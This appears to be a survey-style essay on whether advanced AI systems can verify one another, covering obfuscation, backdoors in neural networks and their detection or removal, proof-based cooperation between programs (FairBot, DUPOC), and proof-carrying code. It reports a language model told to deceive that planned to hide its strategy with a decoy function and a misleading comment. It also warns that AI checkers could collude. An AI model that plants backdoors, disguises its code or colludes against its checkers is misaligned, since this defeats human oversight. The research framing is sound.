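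Under these strict definitions, a system lacks human-level reasoning if it fails on even one strange program, though the paper acknowledges that such a system might still solve a vast number of interesting problems. The proof also doesn't show that people have an insight that machines lack. A could follow the same argument and conclude "if I am accurate, G always stops". People conclude that G always stops only because they assume that A is accurate, and if that assumption is wrong, their proof fails. A better system could handle G, but the same construction would then produce another program that it couldn't handle.

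Programs like G are unusual because they refer to the inspector. A superintelligence reasoning about how another superintelligence would inspect it would come closer to this than ordinary programs do, but would not necessarily fall into the blind spot.

### What remains possible

These results do not rule out a proof about a particular program. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI, but he grants that one can verify a fixed tic-tac-toe program from its source code. Each of the board's nine squares is empty or holds an X or an O, so there are at most 19,683 positions to check. A superintelligence has vastly more possible states, but the theorems do not show that it must be a program whose trustworthiness nobody can determine.

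A problem that is undecidable in general can sometimes be solved case by case. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that writes the most symbols before halting, among all halting machines with the same number of states. No algorithm can identify busy beavers of every size. In 2021, Alfonseca and colleagues mentioned about 40 five-state machines that people believed would never halt, though nobody had proved it. Researchers have since settled the five-state case. Alfonseca and colleagues explain that the problem is solvable for any given size, but the methods must become more complex without limit as the machines grow.

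A programmer can also write a program so that its properties are easy to prove. A programmer who has just written a loop usually knows why it will end and can record the reason. An inspector who receives only the finished code has to rediscover that reason, if there is one. Rice's theorem applies to inspectors who must handle arbitrary code, so it does not stop a programmer from writing only programs that come with proofs.

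An inspector can guarantee some facts about a program's behavior by applying a rule to its text. Suppose the inspector accepts only programs whose loops all count down from a fixed number and which have no other way to repeat a step. Anyone can check this by reading the code, and every program that passes will stop. Many programs that fail the check would also stop, so the inspector answers "unknown" for any program that fails. This procedure is sound and always finishes, and it is compatible with Rice's theorem because it isn't complete.

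So the theorems alone are a weak reason to think that a superintelligence could never verify another one. They are a better reason to think that verification requires the inspected system to help, or at least not resist. A system that wants to deceive the inspector can choose code that is hard to understand, and cryptography gives some idea of how hard that code can be to understand.

### Programs that hide how they work

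An obfuscator is a program that rewrites other programs to make them much harder to understand without changing their behavior. If an obfuscator were perfect, having the rewritten code would reveal no more than running the program without seeing its code. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2001) proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* that no obfuscator can do this for every program.

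The proof uses a program whose code, however scrambled, reveals a secret that its behavior does not. The program contains a hidden password and gives a special reply to it. It also accepts other programs as input, and prints the secret if it receives one that gives the same special reply to the password. Anyone who has the code can feed the program a copy of itself and read the secret. Someone who can only send inputs to a sealed computer running the program has no copy to feed it, and would have to guess the password.

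That should give an inspector little comfort, because the example is a program designed to leak. A weaker notion, called indistinguishability obfuscation, turned out to be achievable. Given two programs of the same size that behave identically on every input, no efficient algorithm should be able to tell which one was obfuscated. In 2021 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to build such an obfuscator from well-studied assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard.

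If those assumptions are correct, the obfuscation would also work against a superintelligence. The security proof shows that anyone who could efficiently tell the two programs apart could also efficiently solve one of the problems assumed to be hard. If no efficient algorithm for those problems exists, a superintelligence cannot have one. Guessing a random 256-bit key is a simpler example. Because the key is random, intelligence does not narrow the search, and a computer that tried a billion billion keys a second would need more than 10⁵¹ years to try them all.

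However, nobody has proved that the underlying problems are hard, and a superintelligence might discover that one of them is not. A large enough quantum computer would also break one of the assumptions behind the 2021 construction. So a superintelligence might be able to defeat obfuscation that people consider secure, but relying on this would mean betting that the assumptions are false.

A result about neural networks rests on the same kind of assumption. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) reports that Shafi Goldwasser and three co-authors proved in a 2022 paper that in some cases a malicious developer can plant a backdoor that no inspector could detect without breaking standard cryptography. Researchers have responded by looking for defenses that don't depend on finding the backdoor.

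### Catching a backdoor when somebody uses it

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), Christiano, Hilton and colleagues give a defender a model and one input. The defender has to say whether that input sets off a backdoor, rather than whether the model is clean. Detecting such inputs would be enough for someone who can watch a system while it runs and stop it in time.

The problem can be modeled as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker chooses a model and the distribution of inputs it will receive. A trigger is then drawn at random from this distribution. The attacker alters the model so that it gives a different answer on the trigger, while changing its answers on at most a small fraction ε of inputs. A coin toss decides whether the defender gets the original model with a random input or the altered model with the trigger. The defender examines the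 model's complete description and has to say which it is. The trigger must be random because an attacker who could choose it could make the original and altered models indistinguishable, and defense would be impossible.

With unlimited computing power, the defender can train many replacement models, each on a small sample of the suspect model's answers. Because the samples are small, most will probably contain no altered answers. The defender then gives the suspicious input to all the replacements. If most of them answer differently from the suspect model, the input is probably a trigger.

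How well this works depends on the VC dimension, d, which measures how flexible a class of models is. It is the largest number of inputs for which models in the class can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers. The defense is reliable when ε is much smaller than 1/d. If d is 1,000, for example, the defender should usually catch a backdoor that changes one answer in a million, but may miss one that changes one in a thousand.

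In general this method takes far too long, though it can be fast when the models in question can be learned efficiently from examples. But Christiano and colleagues also prove that no efficient defense exists for circuits in general, a class that includes any computation of reasonable size. The proof assumes that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible and that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Under those assumptions, an efficient defender can do hardly better than guess on some circuits, even with the complete circuit to examine.

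For some simpler models, though, looking inside helps a great deal. A decision tree answers a series of yes-or-no questions, each of which leads to another question or to a final answer, called a leaf. If the inputs are random strings of bits, only about one in a billion reaches a given leaf that is 30 questions deep. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, the chance that a random input reaches any leaf that deep is less than one in a million, so an input that does is suspicious. To check an input, the defender only has to follow it through the tree once, which takes much less computation than training any replacement.

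Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defense, because it uses the way the model computes its answer. Among these results, it is the clearest case of white-box inspection achieving something that takes a lot of computation by other means. But it doesn't carry over easily to more complicated models. The paper includes an example by Thomas Read of a logical formula whose altered version gives a different answer on exactly one input. Looking for unusual activity inside the formula doesn't reveal that input, because each part of the altered formula receives each possible combination of signals on at least one in eight random inputs.

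### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser and colleagues compare their approach to hand washing. People can't see germs, but washing removes any that are there and does no harm if there are none. A defender might likewise clean a model without knowing whether anything is wrong with it.

Their simplest example is a program that adds numbers modulo n, returning to 0 after n − 1 as a clock does after its last hour. Suppose it gives wrong answers on a random 15 per cent of inputs. To add 3 and 5 modulo 100, the defender picks a random number, say 62, and asks the program for 3 + 62, which is 65, and 5 − 62, which is 43. He then asks for 65 + 43, which is 8. The program gets all three right about 61 per cent of the time. If the defender repeats this with about a hundred different random numbers and takes the majority answer, he will be right about 99 per cent of the time, without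 ever learning which inputs the program gets wrong. An attacker would gain nothing by tampering with the answer to 3 + 5, because the defender almost never asks for that sum.

The paper extends this idea to machine learning. Its methods apply when the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a function from a class that includes shallow decision trees. They give essentially the same result whether or not the original model contained a backdoor. They need no access to the model's code or weights, so the defender gets a guarantee without inspection.

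The guarantee depends on an assumption about the task rather than the model. This suits someone buying a model from an untrusted company, who may be able to check what the task is like. But Goldwasser and colleagues show that some assumption about the data is unavoidable, and nobody has shown that the tasks people would give a superintelligence have such a simple structure. The model must also be accurate on most inputs to begin with, because combining its answers could not repair a system that behaved badly most of the time.

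### Accident or design

These results are about attackers who deliberately hide something. The people who train AI models usually aren't trying to hide anything, so it matters whether ordinary training could leave a dangerous disposition equally well hidden. Christiano and colleagues think training is unlikely to produce anything like their obfuscated circuits. They find it much more plausible that a trained model would be obfuscated informally, meaning that nobody can work out how it works.

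The informal kind has no proof of security, so better tools might let inspectors understand a network that seems impossible to understand today. Training records might also help. Christiano and colleagues describe a theoretical construction in which a defender who had the original secret key could easily spot the trigger. They suggest that the training data and process could play a similar role for a trained model.

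*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), a preprint, gives a more formal reason to think that learning from examples cannot hide things as well as a designer can. It considers attackers who control a model only by labeling its training examples. The labels teach the model a rule for recognizing triggers. If training succeeds, the training procedure is itself a way to learn that rule from examples, so a defender with as many labeled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and recover the rule. If no efficient method can learn the rule, training cannot install it.

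Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules of the same form, each depending on a secret key. With the easier rule, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together, but with the cryptographically hard rule, both stayed at chance. He found no setting in which the backdoor worked but the defender could not recover it.

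The defender in this argument needs labeled examples of triggers, and Kaneko acknowledges that access to the weights does not by itself provide them. This seriously limits an inspector of a superintelligence, because the examples would be situations in which the system betrays people. If it does so only when it can succeed, the inspector may have no chance to collect a second example. Kaneko's result also does not apply to an attacker who writes the weights directly or tampers with the randomness used in training.

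A deliberate designer can therefore hide things in ways that training on labeled examples cannot. A superintelligence that can edit its own weights or write its own successor could also use this cryptography, and an equally capable inspector would have to allow for that possibility.

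## Logic of agents that prove things about each other's code

Two systems that would both gain from being understood face a different problem from obfuscation, because what each will do depends on what it finds in the other. Suppose each keeps a promise only if inspection shows that the other will keep it too. Logicians have proved that some simple programs of this kind do keep their promises, even though it looks as if neither inspection can finish until the other has.

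### Programs that receive each other's source

The usual model is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) gives both players 2 points if they cooperate and 1 each if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Either player gains a point by defecting, whatever the other does. So two selfish players who meet once get 1 point each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

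In 2004 the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version in which each player submits a program that takes the other program's source code as input and outputs a move. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only their own program.

One such pair consists of two copies of a program that compares texts:

```
CliqueBot(opponent):
    if opponent's code is identical to mine: cooperate
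    else: defect
```

The two copies cooperate and get 2 points each. CliqueBot defects against any other program, so a player who submits something else gets at most 1 point, and nobody gains by switching. CliqueBot also avoids the difficulties of the previous section, because it never has to work out what its opponent's code does.

Cooperating only with identical code is very fragile, though. The two programs defect against each other if one player adds a comment to the code, or if one program is in Python and the other in C++. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A list of approved opponents would help somewhat, but somebody would have to judge every program on the list beforehand. Superintelligences from different developers would almost certainly not have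 identical code, so they would need to reason about what the other's code does.

### How two FairBots come to cooperate

Barasz and colleagues, including Yudkowsky, study a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Its proofs are in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms about whole numbers. PA can also express facts about programs and proofs, because both are strings of symbols, which numbers can encode.

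When FairBot plays against FairBot, both programs cooperate, even though each one's cooperation seems to depend on the other cooperating first. Critch put a version of this puzzle to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and all of them got it wrong at first, as he had. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) reports that about 95 per cent of some 100 computer science students and faculty expected defection, even after discussing it for five minutes.

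The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □P for "PA can prove P". Löb's theorem is:

If PA proves (□P → P), then PA proves P.

By Löb's theorem, if PA can prove "if P has a proof in PA, then P is true", it can prove P itself. For example, PA can prove even the modest claim "if Goldbach's conjecture has a proof in PA, then it is true" only if it can prove the conjecture.

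Now let A be "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and B be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1". PA can establish each of these lines:

1. □A → B. If there is a proof that FairBot 1 cooperates, FairBot 2 will find it and cooperate. This follows from FairBot 2's code.
2. □B → A, for the same reason.
3. (□A and □B) → (A and B), from lines 1 and 2.
4. □(A and B) → (□A and □B), because anyone who has a proof of both statements can extract a proof of each.
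5. □(A and B) → (A and B), from lines 3 and 4.

Line 5 is the premise of Löb's theorem with "A and B" in place of P, so PA proves "A and B". Each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit this result to Vladimir Slepnev.

The proof of Löb's theorem shows why the reasoning doesn't loop forever. It uses a sentence, Ψ, that refers to itself: "If this sentence has a proof, both programs cooperate." Suppose Ψ has a proof. PA can check that proof, so it can also prove that Ψ has one. From Ψ and this fact, PA can prove that both programs cooperate, and by line 5 they then do. So if Ψ has a proof, both programs cooperate, which is exactly what Ψ states. We have therefore proved Ψ, so both programs cooperate.

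FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, provided that Peano arithmetic (PA) proves only true statements about these programs. It also cooperates with FairBots written in other programming languages, and with some that use different axioms. Two FairBots can therefore verify each other even though neither has more computing power than the other, and neither has to run the other.

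### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could safely defect and get 3 points. Barasz and colleagues count this as a fault, and designed PrudentBot to correct it. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove two things: that its opponent will cooperate with it, and that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. An unconditional cooperator fails the second test. These are the points each program gets:

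| Program | Against one that always cooperates | Against one that always defects | Against an exact copy of itself | Against a rewritten copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

PrudentBot needs an extra axiom for its second test. To prove that FairBot defects against a constant defector, PrudentBot must prove that FairBot finds no proof that the defector cooperates. Because the defector never cooperates, PA could prove that it does only if PA were inconsistent, in which case it could prove anything. The proof therefore has to assume that PA is consistent, which PA itself cannot prove (unless it is inconsistent), by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. So PrudentBot uses PA+1, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent.

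PrudentBot also shows that a proof of cooperation may be weak evidence of trustworthiness. FairBot can correctly verify that PrudentBot will cooperate with it, but PrudentBot exploits any opponent that cooperates unconditionally. People who cooperated with a superintelligence because they could not check it would be in that opponent's position.

### Proofs of limited length

FairBot as described may search forever, so no real computer can run it. Critch's version searches only proofs of up to k characters and defects if it finds none. He proved a form of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which implies that two such programs cooperate once their limits are large enough, even if their code and limits differ.

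Critch and colleagues call this program DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", and compare it with CUPOD, "cooperate unless proof of defection". CUPOD seems friendlier because it cooperates by default. If its proofs are limited to 10 characters, it cooperates even with a program that always defects, because no proof of the defection is that short. Raising the limit to a billion characters lets it find a proof and defect.

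When two CUPODs with large limits meet, they both defect. The argument is the same as for FairBot, except that CUPOD acts on proofs of defection, so a proof that both will defect makes both defect. DUPOC cooperates with its copy, even though it seems more suspicious than CUPOD. Critch and colleagues therefore advise institutions that are about to reveal their inner workings to adopt DUPOC-like policies first.

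If a program's code is too tangled for DUPOC to prove within the limit that the program will cooperate, DUPOC defects, even if the program would have cooperated. Cooperative programs therefore benefit from being easy to read, which supports the suggestion that superintelligences might rebuild themselves to gain one another's trust.

Searching for a proof can take impractically long, since an alphabet of 50 symbols gives about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of 100 characters. But Critch and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. If both programs try a known proof of mutual cooperation first, they finish in a fraction of a second. It is less clear how large k must be, and Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, lists finding an explicit threshold for a specific proof system as an open problem.

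Critch and colleagues listed ten open problems, including what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues solved this one in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) for a proof system in which swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The same swap turns DUPOC into CUPOD, so the two must make opposite moves. No opponent can exploit DUPOC, so DUPOC must defect while CUPOD cooperates.

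Duclaux and colleagues checked this and their other results in Lean. The work took about two months and 159,000 lines of code, even though many of the programs being studied are only a few lines long. AI agents wrote most of the code, and much of it is reusable for other proofs, but its length suggests that such proofs are far from covering a superintelligence.

The outcomes of some pairings are still unknown. In one, DUPOC faces a program that defects if it can prove that its opponent is literally CUPOD, and otherwise cooperates. It is clear from this program's code that it will cooperate with DUPOC. But DUPOC will cooperate only if it can prove this within k characters, which requires proving that the other program's search, also limited to k characters, will fail. Nobody knows whether a proof that short exists. A longer one certainly does, so an inspector with a higher limit than the program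 it inspects could prove that the program will cooperate, while one with an equal limit might not be able to.

### Running the opponent instead of proving things about it

Two programs that always ran each other's code would never finish. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a solution that Caspar Oesterheld found in 2019. His program cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it runs its opponent's code and copies the resulting move.

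When two of these programs meet, the first runs the second, which may run the first again, and so on. At every level, the program has a chance of ε of ending the chain by simply cooperating, and every program above then copies that cooperation. If ε is 5 per cent, the average chain contains 20 programs. A program that always defects gets cooperation from one of these programs only 5 per cent of the time, so it averages 1.1 points, when it could have had 2 by cooperating.

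This method needs no proofs, so it suits a neural network better, since anyone who has the network's code can run it. But it needs much more computation when there are more players. If each program runs two others, each with a probability of 95 per cent, it starts 1.9 new simulations on average, which leads to about 600 simulations ten levels down. Like any simulation, it also covers only one situation at a time.

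*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that a program that simulates its opponent and a proof-based FairBot cooperate with each other. So, at least in this game, two agents need not agree beforehand on how to inspect each other.

### Trusting an equal or a successor

FairBot verifies one move, but an agent that builds a successor, or lets an equal act on its behalf, has to approve decisions that nobody has made yet. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in 2013. According to their announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, they modeled self-modification with agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals. The term "tiling" comes from the repeating pattern that results.

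Imagine an agent that acts only when it has proved in PA that the action is safe. It is considering whether to build a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same axioms. It knows that the successor will do something only after proving it safe. To approve the successor, it therefore needs to establish, for every action the successor might take:

□(the action is safe) → the action is safe.

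This is again the premise of Löb's theorem, and PA can prove that premise only for actions it can already prove safe. The agent would therefore have to prove each action safe in advance, so a successor that can find proofs its builder cannot would be of little use. This problem, called the Löbian obstacle, also prevents two agents of the same logical strength from adopting the general rule "whatever the other proves is true".

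The obstacle applies only to proofs an agent has not seen. The agent can check a particular proof from another agent line by line and accept the conclusion, but it cannot approve all the other agent's future proofs in advance. A superintelligence that could demand a proof before every important action might be able to work within this limit, but one that had to give up control permanently could not.

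The same theorem thus helps two FairBots and hinders a builder. A FairBot acts on any proof it finds, without having to establish that its proof system is reliable. We, not the FairBot, conclude that nobody can exploit it, assuming that PA is sound.

One remedy is for an agent to trust only proofs in systems weaker than its own. PA+1 can accept any proof in PA that a program never does some harmful thing. If the program did do it, PA could also prove that by following the program step by step, and PA would then be inconsistent, which PA+1 rules out. An agent that uses PA+100 could therefore approve a successor that uses PA+99, and so on, but the chain ends after a hundred successors. Two equally strong agents can't use this remedy to verify each other, because each would need a stronger system than the other.

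Researchers at MIRI treated the obstacle as part of the wider problem of reasoning about an agent more intelligent than oneself, which they call Vingean reflection after the novelist Vernor Vinge. Anyone who could predict such an agent's every move would be at least as intelligent as the agent, so its builder has to reason about what all its moves will have in common. For example, a chess novice can be confident of losing to a grandmaster without knowing which moves the grandmaster will play. But that confidence comes from the grandmaster's record, and a new superintelligence has no comparable record.

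Some logicians have tried to avoid the obstacle by changing the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) proposes logics meant to do this, but leaves open whether agents that used them would cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Removing the obstacle might also remove FairBot's way of cooperating.

Other researchers replace proof with probability. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents who reason probabilistically. Armstrong did not show that such agents would approve similar successors, but Demski and colleagues sketch results of this kind for agents that choose the action with the highest expected value.

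Logical induction, which MIRI researchers introduced in 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Levine describes it as a stock market. Each statement's price is its probability, which changes from day to day while a slow process of deduction reveals more theorems. No efficient trading strategy that risks a limited amount may be able to make unlimited profits. An agent could use these prices to estimate how likely an unfamiliar program is to cooperate before it finds a proof either way. The MIRI researchers also proved that, in the long run, a reasoner using this method trusts its own later estimates. Roughly, if it learns that it will later give a statement a probability of at least 90 per cent, it gives the statement about that probability now.

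This is much closer to what trust in a successor requires, but the guarantee covers only the long run. A trading strategy may still make a limited profit, so the prices may be badly wrong on any given day. A few early mistakes matter little to someone who deals with millions of similar programs, but a party that must decide once whether to hand its resources to a superintelligence gets no useful guarantee about that decision.

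### Language models as players

Today's language models can't prove much about each other, but they can read and write programs that play these games. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave 12 models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The programs averaged 76 lines, and 85 of them made random choices.

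The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6 per cent of the time. When a scrambler replaced the names in the code with random strings, its accuracy fell only to 84.2 per cent, so it was not relying on helpful names. Reasoning step by step made some models much more accurate. Mistral Small, for example, went from 40.2 to 79.7 per cent on the original code. All the models were less accurate on programs that made random choices.

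These were 2025 models, and newer ones would probably do better. But the task was also far easier than judging trustworthiness. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner obtained the correct answers by running each program for ten rounds, so reading the code was less reliable than a black-box test that took very little compute. Renaming variables also hides far less than cryptographic obfuscation does. Even 88 per cent is not much to rely on. If it were the chance that a program would keep a deal, the deal would be worth making only when the possible loss was less than about seven times the possible gain.

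In a second experiment, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other in the prisoner's dilemma and in a game of collecting coins on a grid. Some copies were instructed simply to maximize their score, some to do so cooperatively, and others to deceive where it helped. Each program played ten rounds, then each copy received the other's code and the results and wrote a new program. A run consisted of ten such cycles, and each pairing had ten runs.

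The programs could also analyze their opponent's current code during play. They did this most in the first cycle and much less afterwards, when the models relied more on what had happened in earlier cycles. In the prisoner's dilemma, they settled on simple strategies that repay cooperation with cooperation. Two superintelligences deciding whether to merge could not rely on repeated play in this way.

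The deceptive models did not substantially outscore their opponents. But one of them, having been told that its opponent would read its code, planned to disguise a program that looked one move ahead as one that followed a simpler rule. It told the programmer to include a decoy function and a misleading comment, and never to mention "simulation" in the code. The finished program contained neither the decoy nor the comment, and anyone who traced its main loop could see the look-ahead.

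Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated populations in which the more successful types of model became more common. In the coin game, the plain score-maximizers took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, both a cooperative population and a deceptive one were stable, so being able to read code did not guarantee a cooperative outcome.

In a third experiment, pairs of DeepSeek-V3 agents wrote programs meant to cooperate with similar code. They could not agree on a text beforehand, so CliqueBot would have failed. Over ten runs of 20 rounds, their programs cooperated in 85.5 per cent of moves, and in 305 of the 306 cases where both had cooperated in the previous round. But both agents had instructions to look for similarity, and the suggested methods included counting how often words such as "COOPERATE" appeared. An opponent that knew this could fill its code with the word and defect. *Policy-Conditioned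 Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models as approximate interpreters of other agents' programs. An approximate interpreter can handle code for which no short proof exists, but it lacks FairBot's guarantee against exploitation, which depends on having a proof.

### What the theorems take for granted

FairBot's proof is about the code that FairBot receives, which may not be the code that its opponent runs.

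Cooperation also depends on how much the players can learn about each other's code. Duclaux and colleagues study players who receive only partial information about each other's programs. They prove that if each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other but makes a different move, the only stable outcomes in fixed programs are those of the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means that both players defect. Their example is black-box testing, where a player that recognizes the test inputs can behave well on those alone.

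The same reasoning applies to an inspector who has all the weights but cannot tell whether a network has a backdoor. Having the weights does not help that inspector cooperate. In simulations with eight programs, Duclaux and colleagues found that cooperation generally rose as the players learned more about each other. They warn that AI systems meant to check one another might use this information to collude. Like Drexler, they suggest controlling how much such systems can know about each other.

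The requirement that neural networks most clearly fail is that short proofs exist. Line 1 of the FairBot argument is that if there is a proof of cooperation, the other program will find it and cooperate. This follows from a few lines of FairBot's code. The corresponding claim for a neural network is that it will cooperate whenever it has a proof that its opponent will, however the proof is worded and whatever else is in the input. Nobody knows how to prove that about a large network, and even a model that is excellent at finding proofs may not act on them.

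One can prove what a network does with a particular input by writing out the arithmetic. For a network with a trillion weights, this takes on the order of a trillion steps for each word it produces. In these games, however, the input has to include the opponent's code, and a model that can read a million tokens at a time cannot fit another model's trillion weights into its input.

Randomness is a smaller problem. Critch and colleagues describe a version of DUPOC that cooperates with probability q if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with at least that probability. With q at 99 per cent and a large enough limit on proof length, two such programs both cooperate at least 98 per cent of the time. Critch and colleagues also argue that any highly general reasoner will have the abilities their theorems require, such as representing its own chains of reasoning and the resources they use.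 That may be true of a superintelligence, but being able to reason about proofs would not make its weights any easier to prove things about.

A network could instead leave the decision to a short program, like the representatives that two superintelligences might send to negotiate. Others could then prove things about that program, though not about the network.

Finally, the players have to know which moves are available and agree on which one counts as cooperation, as they do in the two-move prisoner's dilemma. Critch and colleagues consider adding a third move, "encroach", which is more tempting and more harmful than defecting. A sensible agent would aim for mutual cooperation, fall back on mutual defection, and encroach only as a last resort. In 2022 they listed designing such an agent, with limited proof searches, as an open problem. Two superintelligences would have far more than three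 options, and some of the most harmful might be known to only one of them.

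## Proofs supplied by the system being inspected

FairBot has to find its own proof that its opponent will cooperate. An inspector could instead require the opponent to supply that proof, as a certificate that a simple program can check. The inspector then only has to confirm that every step of the proof follows from earlier ones, which doesn't require understanding the inspected system, and reject any system whose proof is missing or wrong.

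This puts the burden on the party that wants approval, so Rice's theorem is no obstacle.

### Code that arrives with its own proof

An operating system's kernel, the program that controls the rest of the computer, sometimes has to run an outside developer's code inside itself, where one bad write to memory could crash the machine. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) proposed a solution called proof-carrying code. The kernel's designer publishes a safety policy, and the outside developer attaches a proof that the code obeys it. Before running the code, the kernel computes the conditions that would make it safe and checks that the proof establishes exactly those conditions.

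Suppose the kernel keeps a table in which each entry has a tag and a piece of data. The policy lets a program read both, but change the data only if the tag is not zero. A stranger's program reads the tag, stops if it is zero, and otherwise writes new data. The kernel works backwards through the program from the last instruction and notes a condition wherever the program reads or writes memory. The write instruction adds the condition "writing here is allowed". The test before it turns this into "if the tag is not zero, writing here is allowed", which follows directly from the policy, so the proof is short.

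Because the kernel derives the condition from the code, an attacker can't substitute a valid proof of some other statement. Altering the code usually alters the condition too, and the old proof no longer proves it. The kernel accepts an altered program only if it comes with a valid proof of its own condition, in which case the program still obeys the policy.

Necula and Lee tried this on four packet filters, small programs that decide which network messages an application receives. The filters had between 8 and 47 instructions, and their proofs were about three times as long as the code. Checking a proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds. After that, the filters needed no further checks and ran about ten times as fast as standard filters, which the kernel had to monitor at every step.

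None of these filters contained a loop. For a program with loops, somebody also has to supply a statement that stays true on every pass through the loop, and no method can find such statements for every program. Necula and Lee thought the difficulty of generating proofs automatically was one of the most serious obstacles to wider use. Colby, Lee and Necula (2000) later demonstrated a tool that translated Java programs into machine code and produced a proof that the machine code obeyed Java's rules about data types.

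The policies in these experiments were modest. A packet filter could obey its policy perfectly and still discard every message its user needed.

### Checkers small enough to read

Users of this method have to trust the checker, so its designers try to keep it small. Necula and Lee's took about five pages of code, and they pointed out that a programmer who distrusted it could easily write another. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (2002) describes a system for proof-carrying code in which everything the user has to trust, including the definition of safety, comes to less than 2,700 lines. *Provably safe systems* (2023), by the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, mentions a 300-line checker for Metamath, a language for writing formal proofs, that can check proofs in the set theory underlying most of modern mathematics.

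A proof checker can be small enough for a person to read in full, so it might end the regress of interpreters. It can stay small even if a superintelligence wrote the proof and the proof runs to millions of lines. However, a superintelligence could look for a bug that makes the checker accept a false proof. Several checkers written by different programmers would be harder to exploit, because the same false proof would have to pass them all. They would still depend on compilers and chips that are far too complicated for anyone to read in full.

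### How a weak checker can test strong work

A checker doesn't always have to go through every step. In 1977 the Latvian mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check the multiplication of two matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Suppose a powerful computer receives two matrices, A and B, each with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, and returns a third, C, that is supposed to be their product. The schoolbook method takes 10,000 multiplications for each of the 100 million entries in C, or a trillion in total.

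Freivalds' test starts with a random list, r, of 10,000 zeros and ones. The checker multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares the answer with C multiplied by r. If C is correct, the two answers agree. Each of the three products takes 100 million multiplications, so a round takes 300 million.

If C is wrong, it has at least one wrong entry. With the other numbers in r fixed, changing the number that multiplies this entry from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two answers in that row, so the difference can't be zero for both values. Each round therefore has at least a one-half chance of exposing the error. After 20 rounds, the checker has done about 6 billion multiplications, less than a hundredth of the work of the schoolbook method, and the chance that it has missed an error is below one in a million.

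That figure is the same however intelligent the other computer is, as long as it has to hand over C before it learns r. If it could predict r, it could choose errors that cancel out. The checker therefore mainly needs random numbers that nobody else can guess.

Neural networks consist largely of matrix multiplications, so tests of this kind can help confirm that somebody has run a network correctly. They don't show that the network is trustworthy, because a treacherous network's arithmetic can also be correct.

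Checking a proof isn't always much easier than producing one. Someone can show that a number is not prime by giving two smaller numbers that multiply to it. No similarly obvious certificate exists for the claim that a network does not misbehave on any possible input. Most computer scientists believe that no proof system has a short proof of every true claim of this form.

### Questioning the prover

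In an interactive proof, the verifier can question the prover, which lets it check more than it could with a written proof. Goldwasser and two colleagues introduced the idea in 1985. The verifier doesn't trust the prover, which may have unlimited computing power. The verifier is much weaker but can make random choices.

For example, a color-blind person can test a friend's claim that two otherwise identical balls have different colors. He holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks his friend whether he did. If the balls have the same color, the friend can only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. If the friend succeeds, the color-blind person has good evidence of a difference he can't see, which is encouraging if superintelligences think in concepts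 that people lack. He still doesn't know what the colors look like, or whether the difference matters.

Adi Shamir later proved that interactive proofs exist for every problem that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long the solution takes. This covers the case that Melo and colleagues describe, in which people have written a judge that recognizes unacceptable outputs. In principle, a superintelligence could convince a far weaker verifier that the judge would accept a network's output for every input of a given length, even though the verifier could never test them all.

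The known general methods require the prover to do an amount of work that grows with the number of possible inputs. No superintelligence could do that much work, even for short messages. The prover would have to find some regularity in the network that allowed a shorter argument, which is more likely if somebody designed the network to have such a regularity.

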